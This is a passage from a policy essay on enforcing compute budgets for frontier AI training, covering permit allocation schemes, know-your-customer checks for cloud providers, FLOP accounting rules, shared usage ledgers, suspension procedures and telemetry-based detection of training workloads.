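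An auction at least directs the money from scarcity to the public. Suppose the firms in the example make these bids for the 90 units:

- The largest firm offers $10 million a unit for its first 40 units and $6 million for another 20.
- The new firm offers $9 million a unit for 15.
- The middle firm offers $8 million a unit for 30.
- The smallest firm offers $5 million a unit for 10.

The authority accepts the highest bids until it runs out of units. The largest firm gets 45, the middle firm 30 and the new firm 15. If each winner pays the lowest accepted bid, $6 million per unit, the auction raises $540 million. The new firm gets all it wanted, while the smallest firm, which would have received 9 units under grandfathering, gets none. The bids measure how much profit each firm expects and how much money it can raise. They don't measure safety, and a firm that spends little on precautions may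 be able to bid more.

Computation is also awkward to sell in small pieces, because a developer planning a run of 40 units may have no use for 25. Spectrum auctions face the same problem when a phone company needs licences in neighbouring areas, and some accept bids for a whole package. According to Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025), Paul Milgrom, an economist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on auctions, is trying to create a comparable market for compute with OneChronos, a company that builds exchanges. That market would sell computing capacity without limiting the total. It also has to account for an hour on a new chip being worth more than an hour on an old one, whereas a permit for a number of operations would be the same whatever chip the buyer used.

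AI Allowances favours free permits because companies might relocate to avoid paying. Christoph would auction permits and spend part of the revenue on auditors and evaluation facilities in countries that lack them. Free permits remove only one reason to leave, because under either scheme a company that considers its allowance too small can move to escape the limit.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, imagines auctions on a much larger scale. The United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and participating countries cap their production of compute and robots. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), governments sell permits to build this equipment to the highest bidder, companies trade them freely, and the public receives the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". The three economists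 treat this as equivalent to a tax on capital that pays for a universal basic income. They think it would be harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax, because companies must buy the permits before building.

A growing total makes it easier to admit newcomers. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, report that countries in the scenario hold growth to one doubling a year by issuing permits to build machines. If the permitted stock of compute also doubled each year, existing firms could keep everything they had, and after three years seven-eighths of the capacity would have been auctioned. However, these permits only cap capacity, so a government that wanted to limit operations would need a separate budget for them.

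### Trading permits and the largest run

Companies can also trade permits they received free. Suppose the authority grandfathers the 90 units and the firms value them as they did in the auction. At $6 million a unit, the largest and smallest firms sell 9 units each, the middle firm buys 3 and the new firm buys 15. Each firm ends up with the same amount as after the auction. The new firm again pays $90 million, but the money now goes to its competitors, who may also refuse to sell to it.

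Emissions trading works well because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it, so a government can let companies decide who cuts emissions. The same reasoning would apply to a compute budget meant to limit electricity use or the total amount of AI work in the economy.

Frontier training is different because one run of 90 units may produce a far more capable and dangerous model than nine runs of 10. Under grandfathering without trade, the largest possible run in the example is 54 units. If the largest firm bought every permit on the market, it could do a run of 90. The largest possible run would then be two-thirds bigger, even though the total was unchanged and every firm had obeyed the rules. If the middle firm saved its 27 units a year for three years, it could use 81 on one model. Two firms could also pool their permits by merging, even if the government banned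 trade.

The authority can keep the benefits of trade by adding a limit on each run that applies however many permits a firm holds. If that limit were 20 units, a firm with 45 permits could train two models at the limit and a small one with the remaining 5. The limit would have to count compute from earlier runs of the same model, since otherwise the firm could train to 20 units, stop, and start another run from the same weights. Aguirre's cap already does this, because it applies to all the computation that goes into a model.

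Christoph proposes a more elaborate permit system. A regulator would define which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute available for them. Independent evaluators would then assess each developer's safeguards, and their findings would determine how many permits the developer needed per unit of compute. A 20-unit run might require 10 permits from a developer with strong safeguards and 30 from one with weak safeguards. Developers would save money by becoming safer, an incentive that an ordinary auction does not provide.

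These multipliers would loosen the limit on operations. If every developer in the example earned a multiplier of one half, 90 permits would allow 180 units of computation. That is reasonable if the evaluators can measure danger, but if they can't, developers will obtain more compute by learning to pass evaluations. Christoph acknowledges that regulators would struggle to define high-stakes runs and to stop developers from splitting their work to stay below the threshold. He would rely on random audits and rising penalties rather than police every run as it happens. These may deter cheating, but they would not stop a forbidden run in progress.

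### Making room for newcomers

An authority that wanted to use grandfathering without shutting out new firms could reserve some units for them. If it reserved a tenth of the 90 units, the new firm could have 9 and the other three would divide 81 in proportion to their past use, receiving 48.6, 24.3 and 8.1. The authority would need to define a new firm strictly, or established firms would set up subsidiaries to claim the reserve. It would also have to forbid the new firm from selling its units for a time, because they would be worth $54 million at the auction price and might attract applicants that did not intend to train models.

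Sastry and colleagues describe another method in their discussion of a government compute reserve. Every six months, the reserve's managers might review whether society was keeping up with AI. If they thought progress was somewhat too fast, they could fill up to half of each chip order and hold the rest for at least six more months. Because this rule is based on orders instead of history, it includes newcomers automatically. In the example, the four firms want a total of 115 units, so each would receive about 78 per cent of its order. The weakness is that a firm expecting to receive half of what it requests will request double.

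The table gives each firm's share in units. The benchmark and auction rows depend on the invented efficiencies and bids above.

| Rule | Largest firm | Middle firm | Smallest firm | New firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past use | 54 | 27 | 9 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Efficiency benchmark | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Auction, or past use with trade | 45 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Past use with a tenth reserved | 48.6 | 24.3 | 8.1 | 9 |
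| Orders cut in proportion | 47.0 | 23.5 | 7.8 | 11.7 |

### Dividing compute by purpose

All of these rules divide a total between firms. Lifland and colleagues propose dividing each firm's own compute by purpose, with minimum shares for customers and safety research. Companies may be able to disguise research as customer service, for example by selling model time to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data, then buying the data back. Lifland and colleagues would therefore make companies promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. They would also start the safety share at about 5 per cent and raise it only once it was producing useful safety work without speeding up capabilities too much.

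With total compute fixed, more compute for safety must come from either customers or capabilities research, and Gan compares the two. The company in the model starts by using 50 per cent of its compute for capabilities research, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers. If it takes compute from customers, they lose service immediately, but new capabilities arrive on schedule. If it takes compute from capabilities research, safety researchers have more time before each new capability appears, but the company is exposed to each model's risks for longer. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the chips that will become free when development ends.

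In Gan's main scenario, if customers would receive more than 63.5 per cent of the compute once development had ended, taking compute for safety research from them loses less service than taking it from capabilities research. Otherwise, cutting capabilities research loses less. This result assumes particular levels of risk, and a different estimate of how much safety research helps would change the threshold. It suggests that an allocator should ask how the research chips will be used after development ends, which a simple percentage does not specify.

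### Review on merit

An authority could instead read applications and choose the best projects. This would give it more control than any formula, but would require more knowledge. Sastry and colleagues call allocation a blunt tool because it relies on judging in advance which people or projects will be beneficial, and most users of compute do a mixture of good, harmless and harmful things.

Public supercomputing centres already make such choices. The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme awards up to 60 per cent of the time on the department's leading supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. Researchers apply for a number of node-hours. A node is one of the many computers that make up a supercomputer, and it usually has several chips. Scientists review the value of the research, and computing specialists check that the software can make good use of the machine.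 A successful project receives a fixed allocation for the year and must justify any renewal.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the US National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in 2024, applies a similar method to computing time that federal agencies and companies contribute. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, runs separate competitions for different kinds and sizes of project. In 2025 it added competitions for AI start-ups and other small companies, so they no longer have to compete directly with large scientific collaborations.

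An authority dividing a FLOP budget could copy much of this system. Fixed terms would stop developers from hoarding permits, and separate competitions would work like the reserve for newcomers. A technical check would identify requests much larger than the project needed. The authority would still have to convert hours into operations, and node-hours are harder to convert than chip-hours because nodes in different machines contain different numbers and types of chips.

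The public programmes have a much easier task in other respects. They give away valuable computing time, so applicants willingly explain their plans, and a scientist who is turned down may still rent chips from a cloud company. Under a FLOP budget, a refusal would forbid the work altogether. Commercial developers would want to keep their training methods secret, and many of the people qualified to review an application would work for a competitor or hope to. The programmes also enforce their limits loosely. Oak Ridge has allowed projects that exhaust their hours to continue at lower priority, which keeps an expensive machine busy without harming anyone else's research. A regulator could not allow this, because a developer that kept running at low priority would eventually finish the model.

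## Counting use and stopping it at the limit

Suppose a developer has an allowance of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and wants to rent 10,000 H100 chips for 90 days to train a language model. The allowance is within the range of training bans that Koopmanschap and Barten found in treaty proposals, 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The cloud provider has to identify the developer, open an account with a limit, convert the hours used into operations and stop the work before it exceeds the allowance. Cloud companies and supercomputing centres already do much of this for their own purposes. The difficult steps are converting hours into operations, where two honest providers' results can differ by more than a factor of two, and adding up use across competing companies.

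### Checking who the customer is

Banks in the United States must identify their customers and those customers' owners, watch their accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed similar duties for cloud companies. The checks would apply to any customer whose use reached a set number of operations. They suggested initially setting this threshold at the amount used to train models like GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. The government would then revise it regularly.

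At sign-up, the developer would give the provider its company name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, and lists of its directors, senior managers and board members. For key personnel and beneficial owners, it would also give full names and aliases, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity document numbers. A beneficial owner is anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of a company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider would check these details against government registries, ask what the project was for and investigate anyone the developer planned to sublet the chips to.

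Providers would also report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim's warning signs include appearing on a US sanctions or export-control list, strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding sources, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models needed. Providers would keep records of the customers they refused as well as those they served.

A budget also needs a rule about which companies share an allowance, and the 25 per cent test would not work well here. An investor who owns a quarter of each of two rival laboratories is a beneficial owner of both, but the rivals should not have to share a budget. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) treats several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. That is a better starting point, though a regulator would have to extend it to subsidiaries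 and companies under common control.

Egan and Heim expected the checks to be a light burden. Customers already have the ownership documents because their banks ask for them, and anyone renting thousands of scarce chips already has to negotiate with a sales team first. Verifying the stated purpose is harder, since the provider cannot normally inspect the job. They also cited banking as a warning. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

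### Quotas that already exist

Large cloud companies give each account a quota for each type of machine in each region, and their software refuses any request above it. A new account often starts with a quota of zero for the most expensive AI chips and has to ask for more. The quota limits how much capacity an account can use at once, but not its total use over time. Customers can also set spending alerts, but these usually only send a message, and billing figures can lag behind real use by hours.

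The fixed allocations at supercomputing centres are closer to a FLOP budget. Many centres use Slurm, a free program that decides which jobs run on which machines and records the time each project uses. An administrator can limit the total chip-minutes used by a project's past and current jobs. When the project reaches the limit, Slurm can end its running jobs and block new ones. Under a stricter setting, Slurm starts a job only if the project has enough time left to cover the job's full request, so the limit doesn't end a job partway through. Administrators can also weight different chips, so that an hour on a faster chip uses more of the allocation.

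A cloud provider could enforce the developer's allowance in the same way once somebody had converted it to chip-hours. Performing 5 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 35 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation and 14 million at full utilisation. The software could enforce either figure, so how much work the developer may do depends on which utilisation is assumed.

### From chip-hours to operations

In the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) offers developers a formula for estimating whether a model has reached one of the AI Act's thresholds:

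FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

The peak is a chip's highest theoretical speed for a given kind of arithmetic. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a job achieves. It is always below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and results from other chips. If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

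An H100 has a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, or 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, with the 16-bit numbers that are common in training. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds. At 40 per cent utilisation, the developer's run therefore comes to

10,000 × 7,776,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about three-fifths of the allowance. A provider who knows only the chip-hours might assume full utilisation and get 7.7 × 10^25, which is over the allowance. If the provider enforced that count, it would stop the run on day 59, when the developer had actually performed 2 × 10^25 operations, two-fifths of what it was allowed.

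Assuming full utilisation means that the provider needs no information from the customer and the customer cannot argue the figure down. But it turns the FLOP budget into a chip-hour budget, so a developer who achieves 60 per cent utilisation gets one and a half times as much computation as one who achieves 40 per cent.

Utilisation can vary a good deal within one project. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, applied the Commission's formula to a language model that they built for the information company Thomson Reuters. They divided the training into stages:

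- In the first, 128 Nvidia B200 chips processed long texts for about twelve days at an estimated 85 per cent utilisation.
- Two short stages of training on pairs of better and worse answers ran at 66 per cent.
- In two stages of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and learns from scores, utilisation was 35 and 56 per cent.

The total was 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. It would have been 7.1 × 10^23 at full utilisation and about 2.1 × 10^23 at a uniform 30 per cent, which Chen and colleagues describe as a conservative assumption. The highest figure is more than three times the lowest, for the same chips and the same hours. Chen and colleagues took their utilisation figures from training a smaller model, and the figure for the first reinforcement-learning stage had a margin of plus or minus 16.5 percentage points. These are careful estimates by a developer with full access to its own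 machines and no budget to evade, and a cloud provider would usually know less.

The word "utilisation" can mislead. Common monitoring tools report the share of time in which a chip was doing any work, so a chip may show 100 per cent while performing 40 per cent of its peak arithmetic. A regulator would have to specify that it wants arithmetic as a share of the peak. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, H100s already contain counters that track operations, memory accesses and power use. Engineers designed these counters for debugging, and anyone with access to the chip's firmware interface can reach them, so they are much less useful when the customer is dishonest.

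The Commission also accepts a calculation that ignores the hardware. For a large language model of the ordinary "dense" kind, which uses all its parameters for every piece of text,

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A parameter is one of the model's adjustable numbers, and a token is a short piece of text. The factor of 6 is used because the model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 12.8 trillion training tokens would need about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, the same as the run in the example. If the developer disclosed both numbers, the regulator could compare them with the provider's chip-hours. If the developer reported half as many tokens, the implied utilisation would be only 20 per cent, and an auditor could ask the developer to explain it.

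Either method leaves some error. The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, partly because developers may have to make them before training ends. That may be accurate enough to decide who must file a notice, but it is very loose for enforcing a ban. A developer who reported 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP might have used just over 5 × 10^25. To be sure nobody exceeded the allowance, the provider would have to stop the example run when the estimate reached about 3.85 × 10^25, about 34 days earlier than it would with a perfect meter.

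### Lower-precision arithmetic

Computers process numbers faster when they store them with fewer binary digits. An H100's peak speed roughly doubles, to 1,979 teraFLOP/s, when it uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. If the developer trained entirely in 8-bit arithmetic and still achieved 40 per cent utilisation, its 90-day run would use 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the allowance. A provider who assumed 16-bit arithmetic would record 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP and miss the overrun.

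The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. The alternative is to weight them by bit length, as US export rules do when they measure chip speed, so that an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. With weighting, the provider would get the same total for the 8-bit and 16-bit runs and would not need to know which precision the developer had used. But the 8-bit run could process twice as much text, so if the lower precision made the model only slightly worse, the developer would get nearly twice as much useful training within the same budget. Equal counting fits the purpose of a budget better, but it requires the provider to find out how much of the work used each precision.

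The provider also has to use the right speed from the chip's specification. Nvidia publishes a second set of H100 speeds, twice as high, for a method that skips half of the numbers in a calculation according to a fixed pattern. The 16-bit peak with that method is listed as 1,979 teraFLOP/s, and using this figure for an ordinary run would double the count. A budget that mentioned only floating-point operations would also miss arithmetic on whole numbers, which some AI software uses. California's bill SB 1047 avoided that gap by counting "integer or floating-point operations".

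### Which operations count

Egan and Heim note that developers refine a system repeatedly, so their total compute use may be two to four times that of the final training run. For the example run, the total would be between 6 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer whose final run is within the budget can therefore exceed it when the whole project is counted.

The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer uses an AI model to generate 100 samples of private synthetic training data and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. However, the Commission excludes compute for work that helps only by teaching the researchers something, such as a failed experiment whose results they throw away.

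Casper and colleagues would leave out much less. They argue that a narrow definition gives developers a reason to move work into categories that do not count. Their main example is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". DeepSeek made its V3 model partly by distilling its R1 model, but the widely quoted $6 million cost of V3 did not include training R1. The Commission's draft guidelines counted teachers, according to Casper and colleagues, but the final version does not.

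| Activity | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Count | Count |
| Synthetic data that anyone can obtain | Leave out | Leave out, unless the developer itself released it recently |
| Failed experiments | Leave out if they only taught the researchers something | Count discarded branches of a project; basic research is a grey area |
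| Training a teacher model | Leave out | Count |
| Training a reward model, which scores another model's answers | Leave out | Count |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Leave out | Count |
| Safety testing | Leave out | Leave out if its only purpose is to reduce risks to society |
| Training behind an open model that the developer builds on | Count | Leave out |

Both sets of rules are for thresholds, and some of the differences between them matter more or less under a budget. If the limit applies to each model, a developer could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP on a teacher model and another 5 × 10^25 on its student without breaking the Commission's rules. If the limit applies to the developer's total use, the provider has already counted the compute used on the teacher, so the developer can't avoid the limit this way unless the teacher belongs to someone else.

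Compute is harder to count when a developer starts from an open model. Thomson Reuters started from Qwen3.5-397B, which anyone can download, and Chen and colleagues' total covers only the work done afterwards. The Commission's annex, read literally, would add the compute that went into the original weights. That makes sense if the limit is on how capable a model may become, since a developer could otherwise start from somebody else's 4 × 10^25 FLOP and add its full allowance on top. But if the limit is on what each developer uses, another company's work would count against Thomson Reuters. Casper and colleagues exempt open models because anyone can use them, but suggest still counting those the same developer released recently, for example in the previous six months. Without that exception, a developer could publish a half-trained model and then continue training it with its count reset to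 zero.

Even with written rules, counting the compute used in the reinforcement learning stages of training takes considerable judgement. Chen and colleagues used 32 extra chips during these stages to run models that graded the answers. The Commission exempts the training of a reward model, but these graders were already trained, and their scores directly shaped the new model. Chen and colleagues counted the graders' compute, which added about 6 per cent to the total, but a developer close to its limit would have a reason to leave it out.

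A cloud provider's meter records chip-hours for a failed run, a safety test or a repeated calculation just as it does for the run that succeeds. The simplest rule is therefore to count everything against the developer's budget first and let the developer claim exemptions afterwards. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has the records. The reports that Casper and colleagues propose would suit this approach, because the developer would describe what it did in each activity and why, justify any estimate or exemption, and show the calculation and the final figure. If the developer had used some operations only to test whether a model helped people make weapons, for instance, an auditor could then restore those operations to the budget.

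### A ledger shared by all providers

Billing records are the most mature part of the system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them deployable today, but customer checks only "near-term", because providers would have to coordinate the checks.

A shared ledger that records only past use could let a developer exceed its limit. Suppose a developer with a limit of 5 × 10^25 FLOP has used 2 × 10^25 at one provider and then asks two others for 2 × 10^25 each on the same morning. Neither new job has begun, so both providers see 3 × 10^25 remaining and agree. The developer can now reach 6 × 10^25. Providers would therefore have to reserve operations in the ledger before starting a job, then release whatever the job did not use.

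At a minimum, each entry in the ledger would need:

- the verified developer, its owners and any companies that share its allowance
- the provider, the exact type of chip, the number of chips and the start and end times
- the precision and utilisation, with the evidence for them
- the resulting number of operations and its margin of error
- the model being trained and any earlier weights that it started from
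- operations reserved for jobs that have not finished
- exemptions claimed, and whether an auditor has accepted them
- warnings, suspensions and appeals still in progress.

The record of earlier weights would stop a developer from resuming a suspended run at another provider as a new project.

The ledger should also include output that developers buy from other companies' models, since they can use it as training data. The buyer normally doesn't know how many operations produced the output. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating the number from the price and the market value of compute, and recommend separate limits on cost and compute so that each can check the other. Spending is easier to audit than another company's estimated compute because it appears on invoices.

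Egan and Heim proposed that providers exchange information to catch customers who split their purchases, but warned that US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. They recommended official guidance or, if necessary, a new law to protect the exchanges. As a precedent, they cited the US competition authorities' statement that companies could properly share information about cyber threats. They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists to each other.

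That technique would identify a shared customer but would not add up its use. A regulator could calculate the total if every provider reported to it, and could tell each provider only whether the developer had enough of its budget left for the requested job. Competitors would then learn very little about each other's sales. The regulator would learn a great deal, however, and a mistake in its records would affect the developer at every provider at once.

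Some developers would still deliberately split their compute use to stay under the limit. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, people broke up their deposits to stay below that figure, and Congress made the practice a crime. A compute regulator would need a similar offence to deter developers whose shell companies got past the identity checks.

### Warnings, refusal and suspension

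Egan and Heim propose that providers track chip-hours continuously and issue warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of a threshold. Identity checks become compulsory at that threshold, where customers who have completed them can continue and others lose access. A provider enforcing a budget could use the same warnings, but would have to stop even verified customers at 100 per cent.

With an allowance of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the dates depend heavily on how the provider counts:

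| How the provider counts | 50% warning | 80% warning | Limit | Total after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation | day 74 | day 117 | day 147 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit, 40% utilisation | day 37 | day 59 | day 74 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 16-bit, full utilisation | day 30 | day 47 | day 59 | 7.7 × 10^25 |

Under the first count, the developer gets one warning and finishes well within its allowance. The early warning is the best chance to settle a disagreement. If the provider sends one on day 30 and the developer's own records show that it has used only a fifth of its allowance, both sides have another four weeks to find out why their figures differ.

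After the second warning, the provider should refuse any new job that would not fit within the remaining balance, as Slurm's stricter setting does. Refusing new jobs is gentler than suspension because nobody loses work in progress. Most refusals could come before any computation starts, since Egan and Heim point out that customers usually specify the total compute in the contract.

If a running job reaches the limit, the provider can suspend it in an orderly way, because large training runs regularly save copies of the weights to recover from breakdowns. The provider would let the job save a final copy, stop the chips and block further use. It would then report the customer, the chip-hours, the calculation and the time of the stop to the regulator, which would mark the account as suspended so that other providers refused it too. Egan and Heim's scheme, run by a new unit in the US Department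 of Commerce, would also let the government order a provider to pause or end service to a customer who broke the rules.

A developer could appeal on the grounds that its use was measured wrongly (for example, by assuming the wrong utilisation), that the ledger had merged it with an unrelated company, or that some of its operations were exempt. An engineer with the logs could probably settle a dispute about measurement within days, but disputes about ownership or exemptions may need a hearing. The regulator should decide appeals instead of the provider, which might fear a penalty for being too lenient or want to free the chips for another customer. The EU already lets a developer contest a model's classification and keep working in the meantime. Because a suspended developer can't keep working, the regulator should have a deadline for deciding its appeal.

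### California's shutdown rule

In August 2024, the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have required cloud companies to be able to stop a customer's work. It defined a "computing cluster" as a set of machines capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, connected by network links of more than 100 gigabits per second. The definition did not specify a precision, so the threshold could mean about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak or half as many at their 8-bit peak. The 10,000 chips in the example would fall far short on their own, but the rule could cover them if they belonged to a much larger connected cluster.

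The operator's duties would have begun when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model". Initially, this meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. The operator would have had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, it would also have had to collect basic administrative information, record the internet addresses from which the customer connected, and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models. A California Assembly committee's analysis described these as know-your-customer requirements. The state's Attorney General would have enforced them.

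The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Like the EU AI Act, it set a compute threshold, not a budget. To provide the shutdown capability the bill required, a cloud company would have had to work out in advance who could order a shutdown, which machines belonged to the customer and how to stop them quickly. It would need the same preparation to enforce a budget, but it would also need a limit at which it had to act and a way to count use at other companies, which the bill lacked.

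### The cost of stopping a lawful run

Stopping a run by mistake could be very expensive. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, keeping 10,000 chips idle during an appeal would cost $480,000 a day. By day 59, the developer in the example would have spent about $28 million on its run. If it had saved the weights and could have the same chips back the next morning, it would lose little of that. If the provider had rented the cluster to somebody else, the developer might wait months for another 10,000 chips with fast links between them, while its competitors carried on.

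Stopping the wrong account could also harm other people. A developer may use the same provider to train new models and to run a service that hospitals or power companies rely on. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider a similar risk, that shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. A provider enforcing a training budget should therefore suspend only the training job and leave the customer's other services running, wherever it can tell them apart.

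Stopping a run late can do little harm by comparison. The developer in the example performs about 3.4 × 10^23 operations a day, or 0.7 per cent of its allowance, so a day's delay while an engineer checks the figures would hardly change the model. A developer with 100,000 chips would use almost 7 per cent in a day. The grace period should therefore be set in operations rather than days. One per cent of the allowance would give the smaller cluster about a day and a half and the larger one three and a half hours. The regulator could reserve this amount from the original allowance, so that a developer who used the delay to finish its model would still be within the limit.

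Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. A budget would probably produce many more. A developer with a fixed allowance has good reason to plan a run that uses nearly all of it, so many customers would end up just below the limit, where a small error in estimating utilisation would decide whether they may finish. These developers would also lose the most from a wrong decision.

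Penalties affect which mistakes providers make. A provider that faces a large fine for letting a customer exceed the limit, and nothing for stopping one by mistake, will assume full utilisation and cut customers off early. If it must pay for every mistaken stop, it will hesitate when a customer reaches the limit. The regulator could reduce both problems by prescribing the calculation, protecting providers that follow it in good faith, and fining those that ignore warnings or falsify their records. It could also compensate a developer when the prescribed calculation turned out to be wrong, since the developer would otherwise bear the whole cost of a formula the regulator chose.

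## Telling training from other work

To enforce a budget that covers all compute, the provider only has to measure how much is used. A budget that covers only training also requires workload classification, in which the provider uses the signals it can observe to judge what kind of job is running.

A budget that counts all computation would burden companies that never train a frontier model. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example would reach their limit on day 147, so a company that used them to run a chatbot at the same utilisation from 1 January would have to shut it down in late May. A budget that counted only training would not affect the chatbot, but it would give every developer near the limit a reason to label its training as something else. The provider would also have to monitor its machines more closely than billing requires.

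The provider can rule out most customers before it classifies any workloads. Heim and colleagues point out that no single job can use more compute than the customer's total. Reaching the limit in 90 days takes about 16,000 H100s, and a customer with 500 would need eight years. As long as the shared ledger covers its other suppliers, that customer cannot have broken the limit. Only the few customers whose total use exceeds the limit need a closer look.

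### What each kind of work looks like

The table describes typical large jobs. Individual programs vary a good deal, especially in scientific computing.

| Signal | Pre-training | Inference | Scientific computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Thousands of chips, busy day and night for weeks or months | Rise and fall with demand, with no fixed end | Vary widely, usually with a fixed end |
| Cluster layout | One large block with very fast links | Many small groups, each holding a copy of the model | Often one block with fast links |
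| Power draw | High, with a dip about once a second | Irregular and usually lower on average | Often high, sometimes with a regular cycle |
| Network traffic | Heavy and repetitive inside the cluster, light outside it | Constant requests and answers to and from outside | Regular exchanges inside the cluster, light outside it |
| Memory use | Weights, plus the records needed to adjust them | Weights, plus notes on each conversation in progress | Depends on the program |

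Providers already hold much of this information. Heim and colleagues interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that they often collected data on how busy their chips and networks were, to maintain the hardware and improve the service. A customer would find it very hard to falsify the chip-hours on its bill. It can change its power draw or network traffic by rewriting its program, but this would probably make the program slower.

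The dip in power comes from the way chips train a model together. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the chips first process their shares of the data at high power. Power then drops by about 30 per cent while they exchange results so that every copy of the model gets the same update. Text generation doesn't produce this regular pattern, because the serving software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step.

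Some lawful work also has a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues mention servers that only read prompts, and companies that run a model over a large batch of documents overnight. Power alone also cannot distinguish training from climate simulation, molecular simulation or financial modelling, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That paper cites another possible clue, the share of a chip's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, the basic step of AI arithmetic. A provider would need the chip's internal counters to measure this share.

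Memory use is a limited guide to whether a job is training or inference. In a common set-up, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter before any working data, while inference with 16-bit weights takes two. But serving software often reserves nearly all of a chip's spare memory when it starts, so the memory can appear full during either job.

### The outlook in 2024

In 2024, Heim and colleagues divided the technical checks a provider could run on a job into three levels. They considered workload classification "likely feasible" for large-scale pre-training and inference. They also judged compute accounting, which estimates how many operations a job used, feasible by several methods. They thought detailed verification, such as confirming which data a developer trained on, would require the provider to read the customer's code or data, though confidential computing might change that.

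Heim and colleagues were optimistic about classification partly because of a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from a supercomputer at MIT. Classifiers trained on it had reached 95 per cent accuracy at distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs. But they doubted that this accuracy would carry over to a commercial cloud, because the researchers who compiled the dataset had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few types of machine. Even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high when a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Their favourable assessment also left out the refinement stages between pre-training and inference, which have since become much more important.

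In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated classification as deployable only where customers cooperate, and noted that nobody had published a false-positive rate for detecting training from power draw. Better measurements appeared within months.

### Accuracy in the experiments of 2026

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran the test closest to a cloud provider's situation. They read nine standard measurements from Nvidia chips once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and the traffic between the chip and the rest of the computer. Reading them does not noticeably slow the job or expose the customer's code, weights or data. Customers who rent the machine control only their own software, so they cannot easily forge the measurements.

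The experiment covered 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totalling about 117 chip-hours. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Nearly half the training runs were designed to look like something else. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, classified 98.2 per cent of 30-second stretches correctly. It detected 98.9 per cent of the training and mistook 3.06 per cent of everything else for training. On new, undisguised runs, it made no mistakes if it had learned from other runs on the same chip models. Its accuracy also exceeded 99 per cent on a chip model it had no data from, if it had learned from the other eight.

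These results are strong, but no run used more than eight chips. A provider enforcing a FLOP budget would monitor thousands at once. Training might be easier to recognise at that scale because the chips have to synchronise with each other, but Rahman and Tajdari did not test this.

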